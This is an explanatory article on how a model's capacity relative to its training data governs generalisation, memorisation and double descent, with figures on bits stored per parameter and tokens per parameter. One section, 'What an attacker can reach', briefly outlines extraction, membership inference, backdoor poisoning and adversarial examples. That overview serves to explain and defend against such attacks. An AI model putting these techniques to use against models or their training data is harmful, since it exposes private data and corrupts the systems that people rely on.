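# Model capacity relative to data size: generalisation, memorisation and exploitable weaknesses

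## Parameters, training data and the gap between training and test error

A machine learning model's capacity relative to the size of its training data largely determines whether it learns general patterns, memorises individual examples, or, when its capacity is far too small, does neither. A model with spare capacity can memorise its training data, including private details and wrong labels, and an attacker can sometimes exploit what it memorised. Statisticians studied this relation through curve fitting long before neural networks were practical, and most of their vocabulary still applies to language models.

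A parameter is one of the adjustable numbers inside a model. The straight line y = w₀ + w₁x has two, and a large language model can have more than a trillion. Training sets these numbers using a training set, the examples the model learns from, and a loss, a formula that scores how far the model's output is from the right answer. In curve fitting, the usual loss is the squared difference between the predicted and observed values. A language model predicts text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the token that came next. With base-2 logarithms, the loss is measured in bits. If the model assigned the right token a probability of 1/8, the loss is 3 bits, which is also the length of the code a compression program would need to record that token with the model's help. Researchers can therefore measure text and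 model storage in the same unit.

A low training loss is little evidence that a model generalises, since a lookup table of the training examples would also score perfectly. Researchers therefore hold out a test set of examples from the same source that are not used in training. The generalisation gap is the test error minus the training error. A classifier that gets 2% of its training images wrong and 9% of its test images wrong has a gap of seven percentage points. This measure relies on the two sets being separate, which outsiders often cannot check. In *What Carries Forward?*, Islam and Zaman (2026) audited the documentation of 41 language model releases and found that none met their criterion for disclosing overlap between training and evaluation data.

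### Underfitting and overfitting

We can fit polynomials by least squares to ten points along one period of a sine wave, with a little random noise added to each height.

A polynomial of degree 1 is a straight line with two parameters. It cannot follow a wave up and down, so its error is equally high on the ten points and on new ones. This is underfitting. A degree-3 polynomial has four parameters and follows the wave closely, missing the individual points by roughly the size of the noise. A degree-9 polynomial has ten parameters, one for each point, so it can pass through every point exactly (interpolation), and its training error is zero. Between the points, and worst near the ends, it swings wildly and predicts new points very badly. This is overfitting, because the polynomial has fitted noise that will not recur in the next sample. In a typical run, the largest coefficient of the degree-9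 curve exceeds a million, although the wave never rises above 1. The curve's huge positive and negative terms cancel at the ten points but not elsewhere.

The classical explanation imagines repeating the whole exercise many times, each time with a fresh noisy sample. At any input x, the expected squared error of the fitted curve on a new observation then splits into three terms:

expected test error = bias² + variance + noise

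Bias is the distance between the true curve and the average of the fitted curves. Variance measures how much the fitted curves scatter around that average from sample to sample. The noise term, usually written σ², is the part of each observation that no model could predict. The straight line has high bias and low variance, while the degree-9 polynomial has the opposite.

For least squares the variance has a simple form. Suppose a model has p parameters and N training points, with N at least as large as p, and suppose the test points lie at the same inputs with fresh noise. Averaged over those inputs,

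training error = bias² + σ²(1 − p/N)

test error = bias² + σ²(1 + p/N)

and the generalisation gap is 2σ²p/N. It depends on the noise and on the number of parameters per example, and on nothing else. For the ten points it comes to 0.4σ² at degree 1, 0.8σ² at degree 3 and 2σ² at degree 9. (Between the training inputs, where the degree-9 curve oscillates, the damage is much worse than the formula suggests.) With 100 points in place of ten, the gap at degree 9 shrinks to 0.2σ², and the same polynomial that failed so badly follows the wave well.

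As a model grows, bias falls and variance rises, and their sum should trace a U, with the best model size at the bottom. The U is a fair description for smaller models, but large neural networks often generalise well even with zero training error. *Over-parameterization and Adversarial Robustness in Neural Networks* (2024) describes the search for the best size as a search for a "sweet spot", and cites the statistician Trevor Hastie's warning that a model with zero training error will "typically generalize poorly". In the same paper's experiments, however, none of three image classifiers got worse on unaltered test images as they were widened step by step, well past the size needed to fit the training images exactly. Test error can also rise near the point of exact fit and then fall again as the model grows, a pattern called double descent.

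### Three ways to state the ratio

The ratio p/N in the gap formula, parameters per example, is the oldest measure of model capacity relative to data size. An old rule of thumb was to have five or ten times as many examples as parameters. Counting examples makes sense when each one supplies one number to predict, but much less sense for text, where an example may be a sentence or a whole book. Language model developers instead use tokens per parameter. The data is in the numerator of this ratio, so a high figure means a lot of data for the size of the model.

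The third measure, the data-to-capacity ratio, divides the information content of the training set by the most information about it that the model can store, both in bits. It follows from the second by a conversion:

data-to-capacity ratio = tokens per parameter × bits per token ÷ capacity in bits per parameter

*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) estimates the capacity of GPT-style models at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Random tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048 carry 11 bits each, so about a third of a random token per parameter is enough to fill such a model. Ordinary text is far more predictable and carries fewer bits per token. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, or about 1,900 tokens per parameter. Even at one bit per token, which is a low guess, the data would exceed the model's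 capacity more than 500 times over. The 3.6 figure is not universal, since *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) measured about 0.8 bits per parameter when its small transformers memorised random labels.

Token count and information content differ most clearly when data are repeated. Copying every document in a corpus once doubles the token count but barely changes the information content. Liu, Kawahara and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report*, removed duplicates across the entire Japanese part of their corpus because duplication is known to harm performance. Of the 27 releases in Islam and Zaman's audit that published weights but gave only limited access to development materials, 23 met the criterion for disclosing data size, two met the one for the mix of languages and none met the one for the mix of subject domains. Outsiders can calculate tokens per parameter for most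 of these models, but few can correct for the remaining redundancy and estimate how many bits of information the data contain.

The number of tokens in a dataset depends on the tokeniser. *Motif 3* (2026) describes a tokeniser that can merge several words into one token. The model was trained on 12.5 trillion tokens, but the same text would come to more than 15 trillion under any of the tokenisers that the report compares it with.

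Repeated passes over the same data are another source of disagreement. Morris and colleagues trained each model for a million steps of 2,048 sequences, whatever the size of the dataset. A model trained on 16,000 sequences therefore processed each one about 128,000 times, and a model trained on 8 million processed each about 256 times. The second model stored only a little over half of what the same architecture stored from smaller sets, and Morris and colleagues expected the figure to rise with more training. The number of passes therefore affects how close a model gets to its capacity. A count of distinct tokens leaves out repeated passes, whereas a count of tokens processed, which developers usually publish, includes repeated text as if it were new.

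Regularisation changes a model's behaviour without changing any of the three counts. Its simplest form adds a penalty to the loss, proportional to the sum of the squared parameters. With a penalty weight of about 0.000000015, the degree-9 polynomial still has ten parameters and ten data points, but its largest coefficient drops from over a million to under a hundred, the oscillations vanish and the curve follows the wave. With a weight of 1, the curve becomes so flat that it underfits.

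### The 20-token rule and what replaced it

For a few years, the usual rule was to train a language model on 20 tokens per parameter. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so with a fixed amount of compute, developers must choose between a larger model and more data. Early guidance favoured larger models. According to *An Overview of Large Language Models for Statisticians* (2025), it advised developers with ten times the compute to make the model 5.5 times larger but use only 1.8 times the tokens. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), which trained more than 400 models on 5 to 500 billion tokens, found instead that parameters and tokens should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each for ten times the compute. The paper then tested this finding with Chinchilla, whose 70 billion parameters and roughly 1.4 trillion training tokens gave the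 20-to-1 ratio that became the rule. Chinchilla outperformed Gopher, which was trained with the same compute but had four times the parameters and about a quarter of the data.

The rule only describes how to get the lowest loss from a given training budget. It does not account for the cost of running the model afterwards, which favours training small models for longer, and it sets no threshold for overfitting or memorisation. Developers soon stopped following it. *More Compute Is What You Need* (2024) noted that Meta's Llama 3 models were trained on ten times more tokens than the rule prescribed and performed very well. That figure is about right for the 70-billion-parameter model, but the factor is over 90 for the 8-billion-parameter one.

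Recent ratios of training tokens to parameters depend heavily on which parameters are counted. Many large models are now mixtures of experts, in which a router sends each token through a few of many parallel sub-networks, so each token uses only some of the model's parameters. The ratios below use the developers' own token and parameter counts, as reported by Liu and colleagues and in *Kimi K2* (Kimi Team, 2025), *DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek, 2026) and *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (DeepSeek, 2026).

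| Model | Training tokens | Parameters (active per token) | Tokens per parameter | Tokens per active parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla (2022) | 1.4 trillion | 70 billion (all) | 20 | 20 |
| Kimi K2 (2025) | 15.5 trillion | 1 trillion (32 billion) | 16 | 480 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (2026) | 33 trillion | 1.6 trillion (49 billion) | 21 | 670 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash (2026) | 32 trillion | 284 billion (13 billion) | 110 | 2,500 |
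| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash (2026) | 45 trillion | 552 billion (16 billion) | 82 | 2,800 |
| LLM-jp-4 8B (2026) | 11.7 trillion | 8.6 billion (all) | 1,360 | 1,360 |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro's ratio of training tokens to parameters is almost exactly what the 2022 rule recommends if all parameters are counted, and more than thirty times higher if only active ones are. The active count matters for computation, but the total is the more natural choice for storage, because an expert still holds what it learned when it is inactive. However, the figure of 3.6 bits per parameter comes from models without experts and may not apply to models with them. It is also debatable which parameters the total should include. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash has another 196 billion in a sparsely accessed memory module, and including them lowers its ratio from 82 to 60. Morris and colleagues wrote in 2025 that all contemporary language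 models had at least 100 tokens per parameter, but this is false for Kimi K2 and two of the three DeepSeek models if all parameters are counted.

### What an attacker can reach

Whether any of this becomes a security problem depends on what an attacker can control or see. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), classifies attacks by the kind of system, the stage of its life cycle, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. NIST's slides on the taxonomy list the capabilities as control over the training set, the model or the source code, and query access.

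An attacker can gain some control over training data without breaking into a laboratory. Developers collect much of their text from the public web, and anyone who can publish a page there may get a few documents into a corpus. Query access means that the attacker chooses inputs and sees outputs. Some services return only text, while others also return probabilities, from which the attacker can compute the model's loss on a passage of their choice. Control over inputs alone can do harm when the model acts on its inputs, and Vassilev and colleagues cite altered images that led classifiers to label stop signs as speed limit signs.

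An attacker can see the most about a model when they have its weights, the file of trained parameters. The developers of every 2025 and 2026 model in the table have published these. Anyone who has the weights can calculate exactly how the loss responds to each small change in the input. Security researchers call this white-box access, and call it black-box access when the attacker cannot see inside the model. Even with only black-box access, an attacker can build an attack against their own substitute model, and it often works on the hidden model too.

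Four kinds of attack are relevant to the relation between capacity and data. Extraction gets a model to output its training data, for instance by giving it the opening of a document and letting it continue. Membership inference uses a model's behaviour to infer whether a given example was in the training set. The simplest sign is an unusually low loss on that example. Backdoor poisoning adds or alters training examples so that the trained model misbehaves only when an input contains a trigger chosen by the attacker. An adversarial example is an input that the attacker has changed slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice, to make the model err.

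## How much information a model can store

Calculating the data-to-capacity ratio requires capacity to be measured in bits, but researchers have also used "capacity" to mean a model's VC dimension or its ability to fit random labels. These three measures can give very different numbers for the same network.

### VC dimension

The Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of a class of binary classifiers is the size of the largest set of points that the class can label in every possible way. For example, a straight line in the plane can classify points by giving one label to each side. Three points have eight possible labelings, and lines can produce all eight if the points are not in a row. The four corners of a square have 16 labelings, but lines can produce only 14, because no line separates one pair of opposite corners from the other. No other arrangement of four points allows all 16 either,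 so the VC dimension of straight lines in the plane is 3.

A perceptron, the simplest artificial neuron, draws such a line. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and compares the sum with a threshold, so with two inputs it has three parameters. Friedland, Metere and Krell (2018), in *A Practical Approach to Sizing Neural Networks*, summarise a counting argument developed by Thomas Cover and David MacKay. For n points with no special alignment and a perceptron with k parameters,

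achievable labelings = 2 × [C(n−1, 0) + C(n−1, 1) + … + C(n−1, k−1)]

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Up to n = k, this equals 2ⁿ, which is every labeling. At n = 2k it is exactly half of them (32 of 64 for six points and three parameters). When k is large the drop around 2k is steep: a perceptron can fit almost any random labeling of slightly fewer points, and almost none of slightly more. This is the source of the classical figure of 2 bits per parameter. The VC dimension gives only 1 bit per parameter, because it requires every labeling to work. Friedland and colleagues prefer that lower figure, since they want storage without any risk of loss.

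The VC dimension is no longer a guide to storage for deeper networks. *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks* (2017) proved that it grows roughly as WL log W, where W is the number of weights and L the number of layers, so the number of labels per weight keeps rising with depth. But this result applies to weights with unlimited precision. If a computer stores each weight in 16 bits, W weights have at most 2^(16W) settings and can store at most 16W bits, whatever the training method.

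### Fitting random labels

Classical bounds on the generalisation gap grow with the VC dimension and shrink with the number of examples. These bounds suggested that a network with far more parameters than examples should generalise badly unless something constrained it. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) tested this reasoning in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They randomised every label in CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, and then trained standard image classifiers on it without retuning any settings.

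A version of the Inception network with 1.65 million parameters reached 100% accuracy on random training labels, but only 9.78% on test images, which is about chance. Trained on the true labels without regularisation, the same network again reached 100% training accuracy and scored 85.75% on test images. The networks could also fit labels attached to images of pure noise. On ImageNet, a larger Inception network fitted 95.2% of 1.28 million random labels across 1,000 classes. Random labels slowed training only by a small constant factor.

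A bound that depends only on the class of networks and the number of examples must be the same for both CIFAR-10 runs. The random-label run had a gap of 90 percentage points, so the bound must be at least that large, which makes it useless for the true-label run, whose gap was 14 points. Zhang and colleagues made the same point about Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class can match random labels on average. A class of networks that can fit random labels perfectly has a Rademacher complexity close to the maximum of 1, so the resulting bound is trivial.

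*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) points out that the same training procedure also found functions that fit the random labels. Counting only the functions that training finds, rather than everything the network could compute, therefore does not exclude them. Explicit regularisation does not fully explain generalisation either. Turning it all off lowered the small Inception network's test accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about 3 percentage points. On ImageNet, accuracy fell by 18 points, but the network still classified about 60% of test images correctly, compared with 0.1% for guessing.

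Zhang and colleagues also proved that a network with one hidden layer and 2n + d weights can fit any values at n points with d coordinates each. The construction uses d weights to project the points onto a line, which puts them in order. Each point gets a hidden unit that is active for that point and every later one. The first point therefore activates one unit, the second activates two, and so on, so the output weights can be set one after another to match each target exactly. For the CIFAR-10 images, cropped to 28 by 28 pixels in three colours, this takes 102,352 weights, and the Inception network had 16 times as many.

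The experiment shows that a network can store its training labels, but not how much more it could store. A random label from ten classes carries 3.3 bits, so the 50,000 labels carry about 166,000 bits, or only 0.1 bits for each of the network's parameters. Finding the limit requires adding data until the network can no longer store all of it.

### Measuring storage in bits

Morris and colleagues did this for language models, using compression as the measure. A text's code length is the model's loss in bits, added up over the tokens, and a model that has stored something about a text x will give it a shorter code. But a short code can also come from general knowledge: a model may find "17 × 24 = 408" easy to predict because it saw that line in training, or because it can multiply. The method therefore compares the trained model with a reference that has only the general knowledge:

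unintended memorisation of x = code length under the reference − code length under the trained model

A sentence that takes 60 bits to encode under the reference and 20 under the trained model contributes 40 bits of unintended memorisation. A negative difference counts as zero. Whatever the model has learned about the process that generated the data counts as generalisation. Nobody knows that process exactly for ordinary text, so another language model has to serve as the reference, and the result depends on the choice of that model.

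Memorisation can be measured separately from generalisation by training a model on random tokens. If each token is drawn independently and uniformly from a vocabulary of 2,048, there is no pattern to learn, and a model that has not seen a sequence needs at least 11 bits per token on average to encode it, or 704 bits for 64 tokens. If a trained model can encode the sequence in 100 bits, the 604 bits saved must be information it has stored about that sequence. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (Tan, Du and Feng, 2026) repeated the method and checked it on random sequences that its models had not seen. The models saved less than a quarter of a bit per sequence.

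The experiment trains the same architecture on larger and larger random datasets and adds up the memorised bits. For example, a model with a million parameters and a capacity of 3.6 million bits has room for about 5,100 sequences of 704 bits. If it is trained on 1,000 sequences, it can store them all, and the amount of data limits the total. If it is trained on 51,000, it still stores about 3.6 million bits, or about 70 bits per sequence. The level at which the total stops rising is the model's estimated capacity. On real text, Morris and colleagues found that unintended memorisation falls after the capacity fills, and they connected this fall with double descent.

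The plateau rose in proportion to the number of parameters, at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Models trained in 16-bit precision stored 3.51 bits per parameter. Doubling the precision to 32 bits raised this only to 3.83, so most of the extra bits did not become usable storage. *How much can language models memorize?*, the version of the paper presented at the ICML conference in 2026, keeps the estimate of 3.6.

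These figures are lower bounds, because gradient training may not find the parameter settings that store the most. Longer training usually raises them. When Tan and colleagues trained all the parameters of a 2.2-million-parameter model, it stored 3.04 bits per parameter after 16,000 steps, 3.62 after 64,000 and 3.95 after 256,000, and the figure was still rising slowly. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye trained small transformers (the type of network behind current language models) to memorise random datasets. The number of passes needed grew exponentially with the share of the model's estimated capacity that the dataset filled. Their fitted curve gives about 37 passes for a dataset that fills a tenth of the capacity and about 3,100 for one that fills half. Training on any fixed budget will therefore tend to stop short of the true limit.

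The only firm upper bound on how much information a model can store is the size of its weights. A model stored in 16-bit numbers has a capacity of between about 3.5 and 16 bits per parameter.

### Why there is no single figure

Random tokens are an artificial thing to memorise, and other researchers have measured the storage of facts. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, generated biographies of fictional people, each with a gender and a randomly chosen birth date, birth city, university, major and employer. These attributes carry 47.6 bits of information per person. For a million people with names drawn from 160 million possibilities, the names add about 7 bits each, which brings the total to about 55 million bits. Allen-Zhu and Li subtracted the trained model's remaining uncertainty about the names and attributes from this total, then divided the result by the number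 of parameters. The best models of each size stored at least 2 bits per parameter, and none stored more than 2.3.

In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) used even simpler facts, in the form (Paris, capital_of, France) but with random entities. They looked for the smallest transformer that could learn all of them. The table lists their result alongside the others.

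| Source | What the model stores | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Cover and MacKay's perceptron argument | Random labels | 2 |
| Morris and colleagues, 16-bit | Random tokens | 3.51 |
| Morris and colleagues, 32-bit | Random tokens | 3.83 |
| Tan and colleagues, all parameters trained | Random tokens | 3.95 |
| Tan and colleagues, LoRA adapters on the same small model | Random tokens | 2.0 to 3.4 |
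| Allen-Zhu and Li, 1,000 exposures per fact | Biographical facts | 2 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li, 100 exposures per fact | Biographical facts | 1 |
| Basareh and colleagues, 1,560 facts or more | Random facts | 2.04 to 2.19 |
| *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* | Random labels | 0.785 |

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) combines the estimates for facts and random tokens into a range of 2 to 4 bits per parameter. That is a reasonable summary for well-trained language models, but part of the spread comes from differences in what the experiments count. Allen-Zhu and Li did not count what the models learned about how the sentences were phrased, although this also takes up parameters. The 2 bits they did count were usable knowledge, because after a little further training the models could answer questions about the people, which a model that has only stored strings of text often cannot do.

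Several factors probably explain the very low figure in Song and Ye's experiment. Their models had only about 5,600 to 20,700 parameters and stored one label per example, worth 6.8 bits. Training made memorisation harder by using strong weight decay, which pulls parameters towards zero, and dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network. The scoring was also stricter, because a confident wrong answer subtracted from the total. Song and Ye used 0.785 to compare models within their experiment and did not present it as an upper limit.

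Storage per parameter also depends on which parameters are trained. A LoRA adapter is a small set of extra weights that developers train while the rest of the model stays frozen. In Tan and colleagues' experiments, adapters with about 37,000 parameters stored 3.06 bits per parameter when attached to the layers that process each token separately, but only 2.03 when attached to the attention layers, which combine information across tokens. An adapter on a frozen network with random weights stored only 0.71 bits per parameter, because the network's output scale was too small to produce confident predictions. When training could also adjust that scale, which is a single number, the adapter stored 3.23 bits per parameter.

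Numerical precision has a larger effect when it is very low. Allen-Zhu and Li compressed their trained models from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers with almost no loss of knowledge, but 4-bit versions kept only 0.7 bits per parameter. They also tested a mixture-of-experts model with 32 experts, which used only 8.8% of its parameters for each token. Its capacity per parameter, counting all of them, was still only 1.3 times lower than that of an ordinary model. This supports using total parameters to estimate storage capacity, at least for models of the size they tested, below a billion parameters.

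Basareh and colleagues raise the more basic objection that capacity may not grow in proportion to the number of parameters. In their one-layer transformers, the width needed to learn N facts grew only with the logarithm of N, up to 49,920 facts. They attribute earlier findings of linear growth to short training and limited tuning. When they tuned only the learning rate and batch size, the parameters needed inside the layer grew faster than the number of facts.

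But their logarithmic law leaves out the embedding table, which holds a separate list of parameters for every entity. At 49,920 facts, the layer had 4,617 parameters, while the facts carried about 700,000 bits. The layer would have had to store 150 bits per parameter, far more than a 32-bit number can hold, so most of the information must have been in the table, which contained 99% of the model's parameters. When Basareh and colleagues counted all the parameters, the figure levelled off slightly above 2 bits per parameter, close to Allen-Zhu and Li's result. They also cite a proof that a transformer needs only about √N parameters to memorise N labels. This is also compatible with a limit in bits, since √N parameters can hold N bits only if each has about √N bits of precision.

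### What an 8-billion-parameter model can hold

Morris and colleagues mention an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens, which they say take up 7 terabytes on disk. At 3.6 bits per parameter, the model can store 28.8 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes, so its training data is about 1,900 times as large as its capacity.

Disk size is a poor measure of information, though, because compressing files shrinks them without losing anything. Seven terabytes is less than half a byte per token, whereas a token of English is typically about four characters, so the uncompressed text would take up about 60 terabytes. The comparison in bits is sounder. The model's capacity averages out at 0.002 bits per training token, so even at one bit per token, the data exceeded that capacity more than 500 times over. The model therefore cannot contain most of its training data word for word, and this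 conclusion doesn't depend on the 3.6 figure. Stored as 16-bit numbers, the weights take up 16 gigabytes, less than 1% of the 1.9 terabytes that the data would fill at one bit per token.

This average does not protect any particular document, because a model can spread its capacity unevenly. Good language models can compress English to around one bit per character, so a book of 100,000 words takes about 600,000 bits, and 28.8 billion bits would be enough for 48,000 books. A real model could not hold that many, because it also needs room for the knowledge of English that makes such compression possible, but it could still store a great deal of text exactly.

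*Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026) argues that a model's capacity for random facts is orders of magnitude smaller than its parameter count, because regularisation discourages pure memorisation and structured knowledge takes up most of the space. Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments support this for rarer facts. When seven-eighths of the training tokens were junk, the model stored 20 times less useful knowledge if each useful fact appeared 100 times, but only 1.3 times less if it appeared 1,000 times. Adding a special token to the start of each useful text reduced the 20-fold loss to 2-fold.

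The training task can leave most of a model's capacity unused. Tan and colleagues trained an adapter on 2,000 addition problems. Its 2.2 million parameters could hold several million bits, but supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on given answers, stored only about 193 bits specific to those problems. GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that rewards the model's own correct answers, stored about 57 bits and reached about the same accuracy. They then hid random two-digit codes in the training data for another task. Supervised fine-tuning stored 92% of the information in the codes, while GRPO stored none because the model rarely guessed a code and so almost never received a reward for one.

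## When fitting the training data exactly hurts generalisation, and when it does not

A model with enough capacity can fit every training example exactly, including the noise and any wrong labels. The degree-9 polynomial did this and predicted new points badly, but Zhang and colleagues' image classifiers fitted their training images perfectly and still labelled most test images correctly. In linear regression, an exact fit may or may not hurt generalisation, and the model is simple enough that its test error has an exact formula.

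### Double descent in linear regression

Suppose each example has p features, which are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. Such features are isotropic, meaning the data vary equally in every direction. The value to predict is a weighted sum of the features plus noise of variance σ². The true weights form a vector β, whose squared length r² measures the strength of the signal. We fit p weights to N examples by least squares and write g = p/N for the number of parameters per example. Because the features are isotropic, the excess test error (the test error minus the unavoidable σ²) is the squared distance between the fitted weights and β.

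When g is below 1, least squares has a single solution. On average it equals β, so there is no bias and all the excess error comes from noise. If X is the N × p table of features, the expected damage is σ² times the sum of the reciprocals of the eigenvalues of XᵀX. Each eigenvalue measures how much the training inputs vary in one direction. Divided by N, the eigenvalues would all be 1 if the data were unlimited. For large tables with a finite ratio g, they spread out between (1 − √g)² and (1 + √g)², and their reciprocals average 1/(1 − g). There are p of them, so

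excess error = σ² × (p/N) × 1/(1 − g) = σ²g/(1 − g), for g below 1

When g is above 1, infinitely many sets of weights fit the training data exactly. Gradient descent that starts from zero finds the set with the smallest squared length, the minimum-norm solution. Every update adds some multiple of the training inputs, so the weights never leave the N-dimensional space that those inputs span, and only one exact fit lies in that space. The part of β outside it is lost. A random N-dimensional space captures on average a fraction N/p of a vector's squared length, so the lost signal costs r²(1 − 1/g). The noise term follows from the same eigenvalue law with rows and columns exchanged:

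excess error = r²(1 − 1/g) + σ²/(g − 1), for g above 1

*Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (Hastie, Montanari and colleagues, 2019) proved both formulas for large p and N without assuming that the features are normally distributed. The table gives the formulas' values for σ² = 1 and r² = 5.

| Parameters per example (g) | Error from lost signal | Error from noise | Excess test error | Squared length of fitted weights |
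|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 6.0 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 9.0 | 9.0 | 14.0 |
| 1.1 | 0.5 | 10.0 | 10.5 | 14.5 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 10 | 4.5 | 0.1 | 4.6 | 0.6 |

The peak at g = 1 comes from the smallest eigenvalue. At g = 0.9 this eigenvalue is about 0.003, so the training inputs hardly vary in one direction. Estimating a weight in that direction is like estimating the slope of a line from two points almost side by side, where a small error in height causes a large error in slope. At g = 1 only one set of weights fits the data exactly, so an exact fit has to include this error.

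Beyond the peak, the fit can spread each correction over more features, so the weights shrink and the noise adds less error. But the N examples determine a smaller and smaller share of β. At g = 10 the fitted weights are so small that the predictions are close to zero, and the error approaches 5, the error of a model that always predicts zero.

The error in the second descent need not fall below the first minimum. Here the lowest error above g = 1 is 3.47, at g ≈ 1.8, and every model with fewer than 0.78 parameters per example has a lower error.

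The left half of this curve only rises, because the fit always includes every relevant feature. If the fit leaves some out, their contribution acts as extra noise. For normally distributed features, *Two models of double descent for weak features* (2019) gives the total test error as σ² plus the squared length of the omitted weights, all multiplied by 1 + p/(N − p − 1). Suppose there are 100 examples, a noise variance of 1, and 100 features, of which ten carry 4 of the 5 units of signal and the other 90 share the rest evenly. The error is 6 with no features, falls to 2.2 with the ten strong ones, rises to 3.1 when 40 weak ones are added, and is infinite at 99 features, so it follows the classical U shape up to the peak.

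Hastie and colleagues also found cases where the error can be lowest past g = 1. This can happen when the fit omits enough relevant features, because adding more of them continues to reduce bias. The effect is stronger when every feature is a noisy reading of the same few hidden variables. Each extra feature then helps to estimate those variables, and in natural settings the error keeps falling as g grows without limit. With isotropic features, by contrast, a well-chosen penalty on large weights always gives lower error than the minimum-norm fit. In the case with omitted features, the best penalised model has about one parameter per example, which is where the unpenalised error diverges.

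Correlated features can also move the peak. *Shaping double descent in quantum extreme learning through model design* (Meyer, Yilmaz and colleagues, 2026) proved that the peak stays at g = 1 if a measure of correlation among the features grows more slowly than their number, and that otherwise it can shift unpredictably. The formula applies even less well to neural networks, because they learn their features during training. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns against reading the formula to mean that larger models always generalise better.

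### The peak in neural networks and language models

Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018) named the pattern double descent in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*. They fitted models with increasing numbers of random features to 10,000 images of handwritten digits. Test error first fell, then rose to a peak at 10,000 features, where the classifier did no better than chance. With more features, test error fell again, below its earlier minimum. The length of the fitted weight vector also peaked at 10,000 features, as in the linear formula.

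They also fitted curves to ten points, much like the polynomial example but with random kinked functions instead of powers. Fits with 40 and 4,000 functions both passed through every point, but the larger fit was visibly smoother, and its weights, suitably scaled, had a length of 159, compared with 695 for the smaller fit. More parameters made a wider range of exact fits available to the minimum-norm rule, including some simpler ones.

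The test error of a network with one hidden layer, trained on 4,000 digits, peaked at about 40,000 parameters, or roughly 50 hidden units. Belkin and colleagues explained this as one parameter for each of the ten outputs on each example. By the same count, a network would need a billion parameters to fit ImageNet, which has a million images and a thousand classes. But Zhang and colleagues had already fitted 95% of random ImageNet labels with a far smaller network, so the count is at best a rough guide. Picking the right class out of a thousand takes only about ten bits per image, much less than matching a thousand output values.

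In *Deep Double Descent*, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) found the pattern in ordinary deep networks, testing image classifiers on data with some deliberately wrong labels and translation models on two standard datasets. OpenAI's *deep double descent* reports that anything that moved the point of exact fit also moved the peak, including changes to the optimiser, the number of training examples and the share of wrong labels. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore replaced the parameter count with "effective model complexity", the largest number of examples that a given training procedure can fit with almost no error (*Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning*, 2024). This measure depends on the data and the length of training as well as on the network.

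More data can therefore increase the error. The table above shows this when read from the bottom up, with the number of parameters fixed and the number of examples growing. Going from g = 2 to g = 1.1 increases the number of examples by 82% and triples the error.

Morris and colleagues varied the size of the dataset and measured both dataset size and model capacity in bits. They found that test loss rose as the dataset approached the model's capacity and fell rapidly once the dataset exceeded it. For their models, test loss started to fall at around 100,000 text sequences of 64 tokens, depending on the number of parameters. They suggest that a model that can no longer store each sequence separately has to share information between sequences, which leads it to learn general patterns.

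Belkin and colleagues found their second descent by adding parameters until the network could easily fit the training data exactly. Morris and colleagues found theirs on the other side of the peak, by adding data until an exact fit was impossible. The peak is in the same place in both results. But forced sharing can explain only the descent where data exceed capacity, not why a network with room for its whole training set often generalises anyway. Morris and colleagues also saw the peak with random tokens, where there is nothing to generalise. There, test loss can only have fallen because the model went from confident wrong predictions back to uniform guessing, which gives a loss of 11 bits per token.

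Many developers never see the peak. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) points out that double descent generally does not appear in studies of how language models improve with scale, including the one behind the 20-token rule. It suggests early stopping as a reason, since the peak would not occur if training stops before the model fits the data exactly. The ratio of data to capacity may be another, because a model whose training data exceed its capacity 500 times over is far from fitting them exactly.

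### What the parameter count leaves out

In *A U-turn on Double Descent*, Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023) accept that the double descent curve exists but argue that it comes from what researchers plot on the horizontal axis. They re-ran Belkin and colleagues' experiments on models other than neural networks.

Decision trees are the clearest case. A tree sorts examples into leaves and predicts one value per leaf, so it cannot usefully have more leaves than training examples. Belkin and colleagues kept adding parameters past that point by switching from growing one tree to averaging many fully grown trees. Curth and colleagues varied the number of leaves and the number of trees separately. As they added leaves to a fixed number of trees, error either fell and then rose, or fell and levelled off. Adding trees with the number of leaves fixed only lowered error. The peak in error appeared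 exactly where the experimenter switched from adding leaves to adding trees, and Curth and colleagues could move or remove it by switching earlier.

In linear regression, the effect of adding features also changes at g = 1, though less visibly. Below g = 1, each new feature adds a weight that the data must determine. Above it, the fitted weights stay within the N-dimensional space spanned by the training inputs, so the number of quantities fitted to the labels remains N, and further features only improve the set of N directions. Curth and colleagues varied the number of fitted directions and the number of extra features separately, and produced curves with several peaks, some well past g = 1.

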